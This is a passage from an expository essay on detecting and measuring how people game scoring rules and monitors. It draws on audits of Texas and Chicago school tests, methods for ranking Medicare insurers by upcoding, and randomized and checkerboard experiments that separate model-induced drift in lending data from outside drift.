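A monitor can avoid some of these problems with an audit measure, which is a second measurement of the same thing that has no consequences for the people it covers. Nobody has a reason to game it, so real change should appear in both measurements, while gaming should appear only in the one that has consequences. The Colombian household surveys served as an audit measure for the poverty score.

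Schools provide the most detailed evidence. In the 1990s, scores on the Texas state test rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the test to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues (2000) compared the gains with those on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of students across the country and carries no rewards or penalties. They divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores to put the two tests on one scale.

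Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth graders' reading scores on the state test rose by 0.31 for white students and by up to 0.49 for other groups. On NAEP, the Texas gains were 0.13 for white students and 0.15 for students of colour. White fourth graders nationwide gained about 0.05.

The 0.31 gain for white students can be roughly divided into three parts. About 0.05 is a national trend that Texas would probably have shared without its testing programme. Another 0.08 was particular to Texas but also appeared on a different test, so it may be genuine improvement. The remaining 0.18 appeared only on the state test. This division assumes that equal gains on the two tests mean the same thing, although the tests cover somewhat different material.

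The audit found more improvement in fourth-grade mathematics. Texas students gained between 0.25 and 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national trend, though they gained even more on the state test. The two tests differed most on the gap between black and white students. By 1998, this gap was about half as large on the state test as on NAEP, where it had widened slightly.

Klein and colleagues did not establish why the tests diverged, but they thought many schools were probably spending a lot of class time practicing for the state test, which used similar questions every year. They also cited work by Koretz and Barron, among others, that found inflated scores elsewhere.

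A smaller check suggested that the distortion came from schools. Klein and colleagues gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Students who did well on the state test tended to do well on the others, with correlations of about 0.5. School averages on the three other tests also correlated with one another, at 0.71 to 0.88. But a school's average on the state test was almost unrelated to its average on the others, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.21. This would happen if some schools had prepared for the state test much more narrowly than others. The 20 schools were not a representative sample, so the result may not hold across Texas.

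People can also disagree about what an audit shows. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that the paper appeared two weeks before a presidential election and seemed to contradict another study from the same research organisation, which had praised Texas for its NAEP results. Klein and colleagues explain that the other study compared states after adjusting for their students' backgrounds. A state can outperform others with similar students even if its gains on its own test are mostly inflated.

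In Chicago, an audit tested suspicions that researchers had formed from the inputs alone. Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers or administrators who changed students' answer sheets or otherwise cheated. Using the answers to every question from students in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000, they searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and then rose very little or fell the next. They also searched for unusual answer patterns, such as identical blocks of answers from many students, or correct answers to hard questions from students who got easy ones wrong.

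Either sign can arise by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how often the two occurred together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 classes show the jump and 100 show unusual answers. If the two were unrelated, about 10 classes would show both. If 50 classes do, cheating probably explains at least 40 of them. In the actual study, they also allowed for some natural connection between the signs, which they estimated from classes with unremarkable answers. They found cheating in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year. Cheating rose after 1996, when the school system attached more serious consequences to the test, but only in classes with many low-achieving students.

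NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003) reports that the Chicago school system used the method in spring 2002 to choose classes for a closely supervised retest. The 117 classes included some the method flagged, some with large gains but normal answers, and some the researchers picked at random. Scores in the flagged classes fell by more than a full grade equivalent, roughly a year's progress. Scores in the classes with large gains and normal answers rose slightly in reading, and scores in the randomly chosen classes fell slightly.

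The comparison with classes that had large gains but normal answers makes this result convincing. A group selected for unusually high scores tends to do worse the next time, because part of its success was luck. If luck had caused the drop in the flagged classes, the other classes with large gains should have dropped too. Teachers in those other classes had apparently taught their students more, but a monitor who looked only at the size of the gains would have suspected them as well.

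A lender could do something similar by asking a random sample of borrowers for a year of bank statements after the loan decision, and promising that the statements would not affect their loans. At the published cut-off of 0.8, all approved borrowers repay, but half of them have true scores between 0.6 and 0.8. The audit would detect such borrowers if the statements reveal true scores. The lender has to keep its promise, because applicants who expect it to use the statements will game those too.

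## Can a monitor find who is gaming without knowing the truth of each case?

Medicare, the American public health insurance for people aged 65 and over, has no cut-off where scores could pile up. In 2021, private insurers covered 27.5 million of its 63.8 million members. The government pays these insurers more for sicker members, based on diagnoses the insurers report themselves, so they gain from upcoding, which means reporting diagnoses that patients do not have. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that upcoding costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. The government spent about $100 million on audits in 2023, but audits are hard to scale and often miss fraud.

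Chang and colleagues propose a way to decide whom to audit first, using only the reported diagnoses and some facts about each patient. It requires no confirmed cases of fraud and no data from before the payment rule.

### Why the reported rate is not enough

In their model, each insurer picks the share of its members to report as having a disease, so as to maximise

reward(reported rate) − λ × cost(reported rate − true rate).

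This is the usual trade-off between benefit and manipulation cost, except that the cost is multiplied by λ, which Chang and colleagues call the gaming deterrence parameter. An insurer's cost of gaming may come from the risk of a penalty or the trouble of producing evidence for a false diagnosis. An auditor wants to find the insurers with the lowest λ.

In the paper's example, the reward equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the excess over the true rate. An insurer then adds diagnoses until the excess reaches 1/(2λ). Insurer A has a λ of 10, so it adds 5 percentage points. 5% of its members have the disease, so it reports 10%. Insurer B has a λ of 30 and adds only 1.7 points, but 12% of its members have the disease, so it reports 13.7%.

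The monitor sees only the 10% and the 13.7%. To work out λ for insurer A, it would need to know the excess, which depends on a true rate that could be anything from zero to 10%. If nobody at insurer A had the disease, all 10 points would be gaming and λ would be 5. If the true rate were 9%, λ would be 50. If it were 10%, insurer A would be honest and λ would be infinite. Every value from 5 upwards fits the data equally well, and more reports from the same insurer would not narrow the range.

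For insurer B, every value from 3.66 upwards fits. A monitor who ranked the insurers by these lower bounds or by their reported rates would audit insurer B first because its members are sicker, even though it is the more honest insurer.

### Comparing insurers on the same patients

The monitor cannot determine λ itself, but Chang and colleagues prove that it can still rank insurers by λ. If two insurers served the same population, the one with the lower λ would report the higher rate. With insurer B's members, insurer A would report 12% + 5% = 17%, compared with insurer B's 13.7%. With insurer A's members, insurer B would report 6.7%, compared with insurer A's 10%. Insurer A has the higher rate in both comparisons, so it has the lower λ and games more.

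Nobody can observe what insurer A would have reported about insurer B's members, but the monitor can estimate it if the two populations differ only in ways the monitor has on record. Suppose they differ only in age, and 3% of younger members and 13% of older ones have the disease. Younger people make up 80% of insurer A's members and 10% of insurer B's, so the true disease rates are 5% and 12%.

| | Younger members | Older members | Average over A's members | Average over B's members |
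|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate (hidden) | 3% | 13% | 5% | 12% |
| Insurer A reports | 8% | 18% | 10% | 17% (estimated) |
| Insurer B reports | 4.7% | 14.7% | 6.7% (estimated) | 13.7% |

The monitor can see what each insurer reports for each age group, but not the first row. It gets the two estimated figures by averaging one insurer's rates over the other's mix of ages.

When there are dozens of patient characteristics instead of one, a statistical model replaces the table. Chang and colleagues train the model on 70% of the records to predict from a patient's characteristics and insurer whether the patient gets the diagnosis. For the remaining patients, they change the insurer in the model and see how the prediction changes. They average these changes for each pair of insurers and use the averages to rank all the insurers. In causal inference terms, they treat each insurer as if it were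 a drug and estimate its effect on the diagnosis.

The ranking of insurers is more robust than the estimates behind it. Insurers A and B differ by 3.3 points on the same patients, so an error of 3 points would still leave them in the right order. For the same reason, the order would still be right if the insurers slightly missed their best responses.

But a ranking puts some insurer at the top even if all of them are honest, and if every insurer added 5 points, the method would find no difference between them. Chang and colleagues describe an extension that could test whether a particular insurer games by more than a set amount. It requires known rewards and costs and limits on the true rate, and they doubt that it would work in practice. A monitor who had those limits would have little need for the extension, because if insurer A reports 10% and its true rate is at most 6%, at least 4 points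 are gaming.

### What the comparison assumes

All the insurers must face the same payment formula, and their costs can differ only in scale. The government uses a different formula for people who also qualify for Medicaid, a separate public programme, so Chang and colleagues leave them out.

The populations must also overlap. If insurer A had no older members, the monitor would have no basis for estimating what A would report about them.

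The records must also capture every difference that affects both which insurer people choose and how sick they are, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose the disease is 5 points more common among an honest insurer's members than among insurer B's members of the same age, for a reason that nobody records. The honest insurer would look exactly like insurer A in the records. Bastani, Goh and Bayati, in *Evidence of Strategic Upcoding in Medicare Claims Data*, treat unmeasured differences as the main obstacle to finding upcoding in claims. They study hospitals that may report a condition as present on admission when the patient acquired it in hospital, because Medicare no longer pays for treating conditions acquired there. They use differences between states' rules on reporting such events instead of trying to record everything about the patients. This works if the rules affect what hospitals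 report but not how sick their patients are.

The patient characteristics must be accurate. They usually include last year's diagnoses, and if an insurer inflated those too, its patients would seem sicker than they are and this year's inflated figures would look normal.

Finally, the ranking counts every remaining difference as gaming. An insurer that offered free blood tests and found 5 points' worth of diabetes that others had missed would rank alongside insurer A. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not account for good care.

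The method also needs many cases from each agent. A lender that sees each applicant once could not rank its applicants this way, though it could rank brokers who each submit hundreds of applications.

### Why outlier detection misses common gaming

The usual way to look for fraud without confirmed cases is anomaly detection, which searches for records that differ from the rest. It works when gaming leaves unusual patterns, like the 45,000 Colombians with identical poverty scores or the Chicago classes with identical blocks of answers.

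Upcoding often leaves no such trace. Of 1,000 older members at insurer A, 180 have the diagnosis on record, and 50 of those records are false. Each false record has the same fields as a true one, with a plausible age and a common disease. If every insurer upcodes, inflated rates become the norm, and an honest insurer may look unusual. Chang and colleagues raise this objection in their conference slides, noting that all plans have a reason to manipulate their reports.

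A simulation compared the two approaches using 20 agents with 500 patients each and an average true diagnosis rate of about 5%. The agents' patient populations differed by varying amounts, and when they differed, the agents most willing to game had the healthiest patients. Each method was scored by how many of the five worst offenders an auditor would find by working down its list.

When populations differed greatly, seven audits guided by one of the causal methods found an average of 86% of the five heaviest gamers. The best-known type of outlier detector, which scores each record by its distance from its nearest neighbours, found 52%, and seven random audits would find 35%. Auditing the agents with the highest reported rates did worse than random auditing when the differences were largest, because the heaviest gamers had so few genuinely sick patients.

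The advantage disappeared when all the agents had similar patients. Chang and colleagues score each method by the share of the five worst agents it finds, averaged over every possible number of audits. The causal method that had found 86% scored 0.61, and the outlier detector scored 0.65. Most simulated patients had no diagnosis, so agents who reported more diagnoses had more varied records and got higher outlier scores. In effect, the detector was ranking agents by how many diagnoses they reported, which is a good guide to gaming when all the agents have similar patients.

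As the populations went from similar to very different, the first method's score rose from 0.61 to 0.84, while that of another causal method, a neural network called DragonNet, fell from 0.76 to 0.70. The first method gives extra weight to patients who are unusual for their agent, and Chang and colleagues suspect that errors in these weights do more harm when there is little to correct. A monitor can measure how much the populations' recorded characteristics differ and could choose a method accordingly. But a third approach, which paired similar patients from two agents, did poorly throughout, so using a causal method does not guarantee a good ranking.

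The simulated agents followed the model exactly, and the data included every characteristic that mattered. The researchers also chose the deterrence values so that ranking by reported rate would work when populations were similar and fail when they differed. The simulation therefore tests how well each method recovers the order when the assumptions hold, but they may not hold for real insurers.

### Diabetes diagnoses by state

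Chang and colleagues then tried the method on real Medicare claims. Claims from private insurers are not widely available, so they used a sample of 37,893 people whose care the government had paid for directly in 2018. They looked at who had a diagnosis of uncomplicated diabetes in 2019, adjusting for 97 characteristics, including age, sex and the diagnoses recorded in 2018. They treated each state and the District of Columbia as a separate agent.

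They had no confirmed ranking to check the estimated one against, so they compared it with 104 statistics about each state's health care. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which earlier research had linked to upcoding. The strongest, 0.29, was with the share of outpatient physical therapy and speech clinics that were for-profit. The ratio of for-profit to non-profit hospitals came next, at 0.27.

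This is weak evidence. If the ranking were pure noise, about five of the 104 statistics would pass the usual 5% significance test, and two or three of those would be positive correlations. Only one positive correlation passed, with a p-value of 0.036, and the hospital ratio narrowly missed at 0.053. The statistics overlap a good deal, so four for-profit measures near the top are not four separate confirmations. Physical therapy clinics don't usually diagnose diabetes, so the link to upcoding would have to come from something else about those states.

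Treating states as agents is also a problem because a state doesn't submit claims or weigh a reward against a penalty. Its λ is at best an average over thousands of doctors and hospitals. States also differ in diet, access to doctors and how readily doctors test for diabetes, and the ranking would treat any such difference that the 97 characteristics missed as gaming. The ranking relied on an average of about 220 held-out patients per state. If providers in some states had already inflated the 2018 diagnoses, adjusting for those diagnoses would have hidden part of the gaming. Chang and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and note that differences in quality of care could explain the result.

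### Using what happens to patients

Geruso and Layton (2015) found in *Upcoding* that members of private Medicare plans get risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would under government-run Medicare. Insurers say such differences come from better care, since home visits and screening can find illnesses that other doctors miss. The ranking method can't test this defence because it counts every extra diagnosis as gaming.

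A year later, largely the same research group took up the problem in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues, 2025). They start from the fact that a false diagnosis doesn't have the consequences of a real disease. If an insurer prevents a disease, fewer of its members die of it. If it invents a diagnosis, the patient's risk of death stays the same, so the death rate among people with the diagnosis falls below the rate expected from the disease.

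Suppose a disease raises the chance of dying within a year from 5% to 25%, an effect of 20 points. An insurer reports it for 100 people, 30 of them falsely. Among the 70 who are ill, 17.5 die on average, and among the 30 who are not, 1.5 die. That makes 19 deaths, so the diagnosis appears to raise the risk by only 14 points. The share of false diagnoses is then

(true effect − apparent effect) / true effect = (20 − 14) / 20 = 30%.

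The apparent effect comes from the insurer's own data. The true effect has to come from data that nobody had a reason to manipulate, such as records from before the rule began or, in this case, records from government-run Medicare. The full formula also lets the effect vary between patients, and it gives a rate for each insurer without showing which diagnoses are false.

The estimate is reliable only if the disease has a large effect. If the disease raised the risk of death by 2 points, 30% false diagnoses would move the apparent effect by 0.6 points, and random variation could easily be larger than that. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore kept only diagnoses that raised the risk by more than 10 points. Uncomplicated diabetes, the diagnosis in the earlier study, would probably not qualify.

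They first tested the method on simulated loan applicants who had the characteristics of 30,000 real credit card customers and might lie about having a job. The estimates stayed close to the true share of false reports, regardless of how many applicants had really found work. A method that only compared reported employment between groups was right only when nobody's employment had really changed. An outlier detector trained on honest records gave about the same answer whether 0% or 20% of the reported jobs were false.

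For Medicare, the researchers studied people who had moved from government-run coverage to a private insurer. The insurer had not reported these people's earlier diagnoses, so it could not have inflated them, which removes one weakness of the state study. The researchers also included two diagnoses that do not affect payment, for which the share of false reports should be near zero. The estimates for both were statistically indistinguishable from zero, while those for two diagnoses that do affect payment were clearly above it. One of the paid diagnoses was protein-calorie malnutrition, which the government later dropped from its payment formula after long-standing suspicions of misreporting. The researchers used the other to estimate rates for five insurers separately, and two had rates significantly above zero.

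The check on unpaid diagnoses makes this stronger evidence than the correlations between states, though it covers only two diagnoses of each kind. The method also assumes that a disease is equally dangerous under every insurer. If an insurer's care cut the added risk of death from 20 points to 14, the formula would count 30% of diagnoses as false even if all of them were true. Care that good would probably also help patients with unpaid diagnoses, but the estimates for those diagnoses showed no such effect. A more worrying possibility is that insurers screen hardest for the diseases they are paid for and so find milder cases. Fewer of these patients would die, so the formula would count some of their diagnoses as false even though they were true.

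The two studies also disagree about government-run Medicare. The 2024 study looked for upcoding there because doctors could earn more by adding diagnoses, while the 2025 study uses the same programme as its honest reference. If 10% of the reference diagnoses were false, the measured true effect in the example would be 18 points instead of 20, and the estimated share of false diagnoses would fall from 30% to 22%.

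## Can experiments on the deployed rule show that it caused the shift?

People choose their insurers, so a comparison between insurers can always miss a difference that nobody recorded. An organisation can avoid this problem by changing its decision rule for a randomly chosen group of people. That group and the rest are then alike on average in income, health, honesty and everything else, recorded or not. A recession or a pay rise during the experiment also reaches both groups. If the groups behave differently, and the difference is too large to be chance, the rule change caused the difference.

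Suppose a lender's new score counts an applicant's savings days, the days each month when their account holds at least $100. Before the score existed, applicants averaged 10 savings days. The lender now picks half of its future applicants at random and tells them, several months before they apply, that savings days count. For the other half, it gives savings days a weight of zero and tells them so. When they apply, the first group averages 22 savings days and the second averages 15. The score didn't reward the second group's rise of 5 days, so that rise is outside drift, perhaps from higher wages. Subtracting it from the first group's rise of 12 leaves 7 days of model-induced drift.

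The figure of 7 is 22 minus 15. It doesn't use the old average of 10, so a stale or badly chosen reference sample can't distort it. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) shows how much a comparison over time depends on the periods a monitor picks. In its example, an average climbs from 0 to about 10 over 100 time steps. Comparing the first half with the second gives a gap of about 5, though the start and the end are about 10 apart. The paper adds that monitors can rarely check whether a drift alarm was right, because real data come without a record of when the world changed. Better predictions after an alarm are weak evidence that it was right, since frequent retraining on recent data often improves predictions anyway.

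A random split also protects the comparison from data errors that affect both groups equally. If a fault in the pipeline adds three savings days to everyone's record, both groups' averages rise by 3 and the difference is still 7. This works only if both groups' data go through the same pipeline. If a lender runs only the new rule on new software, it may mistake a software fault for a response to the rule.

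### When the groups talk to each other

Applicants may hear about the other group's rule from friends, which can make the lender underestimate the effect. Suppose 30% of the group for whom savings days don't count hear that they do, believe it, and respond as fully as the other group. Their group's average rises to 15 + 0.3 × 7 = 17.1 days, and the lender's estimate shrinks from 7 days to 4.9. If 20% of the other group also hear that savings days don't count and stop responding, that group's average falls to 20.6 days and the estimate to 3.5, half the true effect.

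If nobody knows which version of the rule they face, both groups respond equally and the difference between them is zero, even if the rule caused the whole rise. The lender can assign versions by town instead of by individual, since most people talk to their neighbours. But people in a town also share employers and local news, so 1,000 applicants from ten towns may provide little more information than ten independent observations.

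An error in the other direction is also possible. People for whom savings days don't count are still scored on everything else, so they may empty their savings accounts to pay off a card balance that does count. That would lower their savings days and make the difference larger than 7. The experiment measures only the effect of this one weight while the rest of the rule stays in place.

### Switching predictions in a checkerboard pattern

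Gower-Winter and colleagues' drift detector, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, first posted in December 2024, varies the predictions instead of the announced weights. It checks whether cases of a given kind become more or less common after a given prediction. For example, when a lender approves one kind of applicant, similar people may hear of it and apply.

1. Take one feature, with values from −1 to 1, and divide the range into two bands at zero.
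2. Ignore the model. Predict 1 for every case in one band and 0 for every case in the other. After 1,000 cases, swap the bands. Each stretch of 1,000 cases is a trial, and 1,000 is the trial length.
3. Compare the first 100 cases of each trial with the last 100. For each true class, such as people who will repay, record how the density of cases changed where the pattern predicted correctly, and separately where it predicted wrongly.
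4. After 100,000 cases, or 100 trials, compare the two lists of changes with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the values together and checks whether one list tends to rank higher. Raise an alarm if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

Suppose the pattern predicts repayment for the upper band during one trial. Reliable applicants in that band make up 30 of the first 100 cases and 38 of the last 100. The pattern wrongly marks reliable applicants in the lower band as defaulters, and their number falls from 20 to 16. The trial adds +8 to the list for correct predictions and −4 to the list for wrong ones. If this happens in trial after trial, predictions are influencing who applies.

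The swapping removes the effect of outside trends. If rising wages push reliable applicants into the upper band, the trend adds to the "correct" list in one trial and to the "wrong" list in the next, so over many trials it affects both lists about equally.

To test the detector, the researchers simulated streams made of clusters of similar cases. Each time a case received the prediction that triggers a response, its cluster became slightly more common, or in some runs slightly rarer. A cluster becoming rarer resembles evasion, as when spammers drop a type of message that a filter has learned to block. The table gives the share of 50 runs that ended in an alarm in two of these simulations.

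| Strength of the response | Cases become rarer | One class becomes more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The detector found strong responses nearly every time and missed the weakest ones. Longer trials raised the detection rate because responses had more time to build up before the bands swapped. But longer trials also leave more time for outside events, and detection fell sharply when sudden outside changes came more often than once per trial. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that a cluster of cases drifting from one band to the other within a trial looks exactly like a response to the predictions. An outside cycle that matched the timing of the swaps, such as a monthly payday, would be worse, because it would push in the same direction in every trial. Swapping the bands at random times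 would prevent this.

Across all the experiments, the detector raised false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs where predictions had no effect. A rate of 10% or 20% is far higher than expected from a test set at the 1% level, even with a separate test on each of the two classes, though the researchers call the rate low. One possible reason for the excess is that the Mann–Whitney test assumes independent measurements, while successive trials come from a single stream. The excess matters if model-induced drift is uncommon. Suppose a monitor checks 100 features, of which 10 respond to the predictions, and the detector finds 95% of those and has a 10% false alarm rate on the rest. It would raise about 9.5 correct alarms and 9 false ones.

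### How much traffic the test needs

An organisation would want to run the pattern on a small share of cases and let its model decide the rest, but this worked badly in simulations with a model that predicted 1 for every value above zero. The detector found the response in every run when the pattern handled all cases, in 58% of runs when the model handled a quarter of them, and in 4% when the model handled half. The model's constant predictions quickly pushed the stream into a steady state, which left no change to detect. Narrower bands raised detection to 100% when the model handled a quarter of cases, but only to 12% when it handled half.

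When the model guessed at random, and so caused no lasting shift of its own, the pattern needed only about a quarter of the cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues suggest starting with the pattern alone and gradually handing cases over to the model. The test would then be part of a launch, but it could not help with a rule that has already settled.

The pattern causes many wrong decisions because it assigns predictions regardless of merit. Over a full cycle of swaps, every kind of case gets each prediction half of the time, so about half of the predictions are wrong. If the pattern decided 10% of loan applications, about 5% of all applicants would get the wrong decision. The experiment can also be slow, since a lender with 1,000 applications a month would need more than eight years to get through 100,000.

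The detector also needs each case's true class to tell correct predictions from wrong ones, but a lender learns that class late and only for people it approved.

The researchers also tried three real datasets, on drinking water, loan approvals and card fraud. They added the responses themselves because they knew of no real dataset with known model-induced drift. Detection was close to perfect on the water and loan data except when the response was weakest. It failed on the fraud data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. At that rate, only about one in six windows of 100 cases contains a fraud, which is too few frauds to measure a change in density.

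For comparison, they ran two ordinary drift detectors alongside the model that predicted 1 above zero. ADWIN, which monitors the features, detected all but the weakest responses and did better than the checkerboard, but it would also have raised alarms for outside drift. DDM, which raises an alarm when a model's errors increase, missed every response because the responses in these simulations made cases easier to predict.

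### Recovering natural features under a rule already in use

The checkerboard suits responses that spread through decisions. Applicants who read a published formula respond before any decision, so the lender has to vary the formula itself. If it has used the formula for years, it may have no group with a weight of zero and no record of natural features. In the August 2026 appendix to their Kenyan study, Björkegren and colleagues show how their method can still work. It uses the response formula for quadratic costs,

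shown features = natural features + C⁻¹β + random variation,

where β is the list of weights and C holds the manipulation costs. The lender adds a small random amount to the weight on one feature for some people and watches how much further they move.

Suppose each savings day already earns 2 points, and applicants show 22 days on average. The lender raises the weight to 3 points for a random group, whose average rises to 25.5 days. The extra point added 3.5 days, so C is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. If every point has the same effect, the existing 2 points account for 7 days, and the natural average is 22 − 7 = 15 days. The zero-weight group in the earlier experiment showed the same average, but here the lender didn't have to set anyone's weight to zero.

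With several features and repeated observations of each person, the method estimates costs and natural features together. For any proposed costs, it subtracts the predicted response from each person's behavior each week and averages the remainder to get that person's natural level. It then looks for the costs that make the remaining variation unrelated to the randomly assigned weights. If people with high weights still show unusually high values after the subtraction, the proposed costs are too high.

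For the result to hold, the lender has to vary the weight on every feature whose natural level it wants to know, and people have to know the weights they face. The response also has to follow a straight line down to a weight of zero, where nobody has been observed. Suppose most applicants opened a savings account as soon as savings counted at all, so that the first 2 points added 7 days and the third added only 1. The method would then subtract 2 days instead of 7 from the average at 2 points, and put the natural average at 20 instead of 15. Björkegren and colleagues warn that the estimates are more sensitive to the form of the model when natural behaviour cannot be observed directly.

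A lender can test part of this assumption by trying several weights. In Kenya, the app drew each price from six multiples of a base amount (−2, −1, 1, 2, 4 and 8), and the response was roughly proportional to the price. But those participants started with no reward, so their behaviour is weaker evidence about people who have been subject to a formula for years and may have habits or accounts they would keep if a weight fell.

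Small changes to the weights disrupt the lender's business less, but their effects take many more people to detect. If the number of savings days has a standard deviation of 10 across applicants, an experiment needs about 32 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7-day difference at the usual 5% significance level. Changing the weight from 2 to 2.2 would move the average by only 0.7 days, so the lender would need about 3,200 people in each group.

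Loan applicants often apply only once, whereas the Kenyan participants took part for many weeks. To see whether the method would still work, Björkegren and colleagues estimated the costs from one randomly chosen week of data per person, then repeated this with other random choices. The average of these estimates had a correlation of 0.9987 with the costs from the full data. But the estimated costs run from 0.03 to 184 billion, so a few enormous values could produce a high correlation by themselves. A real lender would also have only one such sample, and the estimated advantage of people with advanced technology skills varied widely from sample to sample. That advantage was 9% in the full data, but the average of the one-week estimates implied that these people responded about 20% less than others.

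The method recovers averages better than it recovers one applicant's natural features, because the lender still can't see which applicants can change their features most easily.

### Using outcomes to tell gaming from improvement

Both designs can show that the rule caused a change, but not whether people gamed it. The 7 extra savings days could reflect borrowed money or real savings. In their 2020 draft, Björkegren and colleagues note that their model does not cover behaviour that affects the outcome. If saving makes people more reliable, subtracting the predicted response would remove a real gain and treat people who improved as if they had gamed the score.

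The lender can tell gaming from genuine change by comparing outcomes between the random groups. The group for whom savings days don't count shows what the average outcome would have been without the response, which past records can't show. Suppose 72% of that group would repay a loan. If 72% of the other group would also repay, the extra savings days were gaming. If 78% would, the rule has made people more reliable.

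To make this comparison, the lender has to lend to a random sample from each group, whatever their scores and on the same terms, because the two versions of the rule approve different people for ordinary loans. With 1,000 such loans in each group, the difference in repayment has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gain of 6 points would stand out. With 200 in each, the standard error would be about 4 points and the same gain could easily be due to chance. Random lending also slightly weakens the incentive under study. If applicants know that 5% of them will get a loan regardless of score, raising the score is worth 5% less to them.

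Predictions can make an estimate based on a small number of known outcomes more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few true labels with many predicted ones to estimate a deployed model's error rate. The same method can estimate a repayment rate. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of 10,000 applicants in the group with rewarded savings would repay. Another 500 in the group received loans at random, and the model predicted that 81% of them would repay, but only 75% did. The model overestimated repayment by 6 points, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 74%. If the predictions are good, this estimate varies less than one based on the 500 alone.

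The lender should calculate the correction separately for each group, because gaming would make the predictions too optimistic only in groups where savings days count toward the decision. The people with known outcomes must also be a random sample of their group, which ordinary approved borrowers are not.

Zhang and colleagues use their estimates to trigger an alarm only when the error rate has clearly risen by more than a set tolerance. They prove that the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long the monitoring continues. The alarm detects the harm done by a shift but doesn't identify the shift's cause, so a lender would still need the random groups.

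### When random decisions are unacceptable

The objections depend on what the organisation randomises. Under the checkerboard, a family may lose a benefit it qualifies for because of the band it fell into that month. Varying a weight slightly raises milder objections, but it can still change the decision for someone near the cut-off and lead people to spend effort on a feature that matters only because of the experiment. An AI company could not switch off a safeguard against weapons requests for a random tenth of its users.

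Fybish and Susnjak discuss a similar problem in hospitals. A hold-out set is a group of patients whom doctors treat without regard to the model's predictions, to show what happens without it. Some of those patients would go without care that the model would have recommended. Hold-outs also measure something different from the savings experiment. Applicants who have read a formula will have changed their features before the lender puts any of them into a hold-out. Their outcomes can show the decisions' effects, but their features will be as gamed as everyone else's.

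Randomising is easier to defend when nobody knows which version is better. A lender might have two scores that are equally accurate on natural features, one relying on savings days and the other on regular rent payments. It can assign them at random without expecting worse decisions for either group. Each group serves as the zero-weight comparison for the feature its score ignores. This is fair only if savings days are about as easy to change for the first group as regular rent payments are for the second.

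When an organisation won't withhold a rule from anyone permanently, it can stagger the rollout, introducing the rule in some branches before others. Suppose half of a lender's branches adopt the savings score in January and the rest in July. If savings days rise by 12 at the early branches by June and by 5 at the others, the difference is again 7. But if managers started with branches in booming cities, where savings days would have risen by 9 anyway, the rule caused only 3 of the 12. Comparing the two groups' trends before January can reveal this problem, and choosing the early branches at random prevents it.

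Choosing the early branches by lottery is useful only if there are enough branches. There are 252 ways to choose five early branches from ten, but only six ways to choose two from four. With four branches, even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. Customers of the later branches may also hear that the score is coming and start to save early, which would shrink the estimate just as talk between groups does.

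If an organisation changed its rule on a known date for everyone it covers, those people can only be compared before and after the change. If savings days were already growing by one a month, their average would be 6 days higher in the six months after the change than in the six months before, even if the change did nothing. Shorter periods reduce this error but leave less time for people to respond. A comparison with people the rule doesn't cover, such as existing borrowers who are not applying for anything, can remove much of the outside trend.

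The lender can also learn from dropping savings days from the score. If the average soon falls from 22 to 15 while other features stay the same, the score was probably keeping it high. Real savers may also run their savings down once the reward ends, so the fall doesn't show that applicants were gaming. Fybish and Susnjak describe a method for digital platforms that tracks changes in what users consume over time, and note that influences other than the model can confound it. Other influences can also confound before-and-after comparisons around any dated change, including the release of Colombia's poverty formula.

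**Shadow scoring.** A new rule can also run alongside the current one without affecting any decision. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (2026) describes this arrangement for digital twins, which are computer models kept synchronized with physical systems. An updated model runs in parallel with the live one and replaces it only after passing validation. This is a good test for a model that predicts the temperature of a pool of molten metal, because the metal behaves the same whichever model is live.

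In the loan example, a cut-off of 0.6 would make no errors in a shadow test, where it doesn't affect decisions, because applicants would have no reason to aim for it. Once the lender published the cut-off and began to use it, it would wrongly approve 20% of applicants.

The shadow period still helps identify the cause, because its natural scores passed through the same software as the live ones. If errors were steady for a year and jumped when the rule went live, the launch probably caused the jump. A software fault at launch could also cause such a jump, but it would be unlikely to leave a fifth of all applicants at exactly 0.6.

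## What should follow when gaming is suspected?

Once there is evidence about what caused a shift, the monitor must decide whether to replace its reference sample, and the lender whether to change its rule. A lasting pay rise justifies a new sample and retraining, because the old data no longer describe the people who apply. If applicants gamed the rule, the monitor should keep the old sample, which is still the best record of their natural features, and the lender should change the rule.

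| Cause of the shift | Reference sample | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the data pipeline | Keep | Leave it alone and repair the fault |
| Temporary outside event | Keep | Wait until the event is over |
| Lasting outside change | Replace | Retrain |
| Genuine improvement | Replace, but store the old one | Retrain if needed, and go on rewarding the feature |
| Gaming | Keep | Rely less on the feature, verify it or move the cut-off |

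After genuine improvement, the monitor still needs the old sample, because people may return to their earlier habits if the lender stops rewarding the feature. A lender can also keep its record of natural features current by always giving a feature zero weight for a small random group.

### When the cause is unclear

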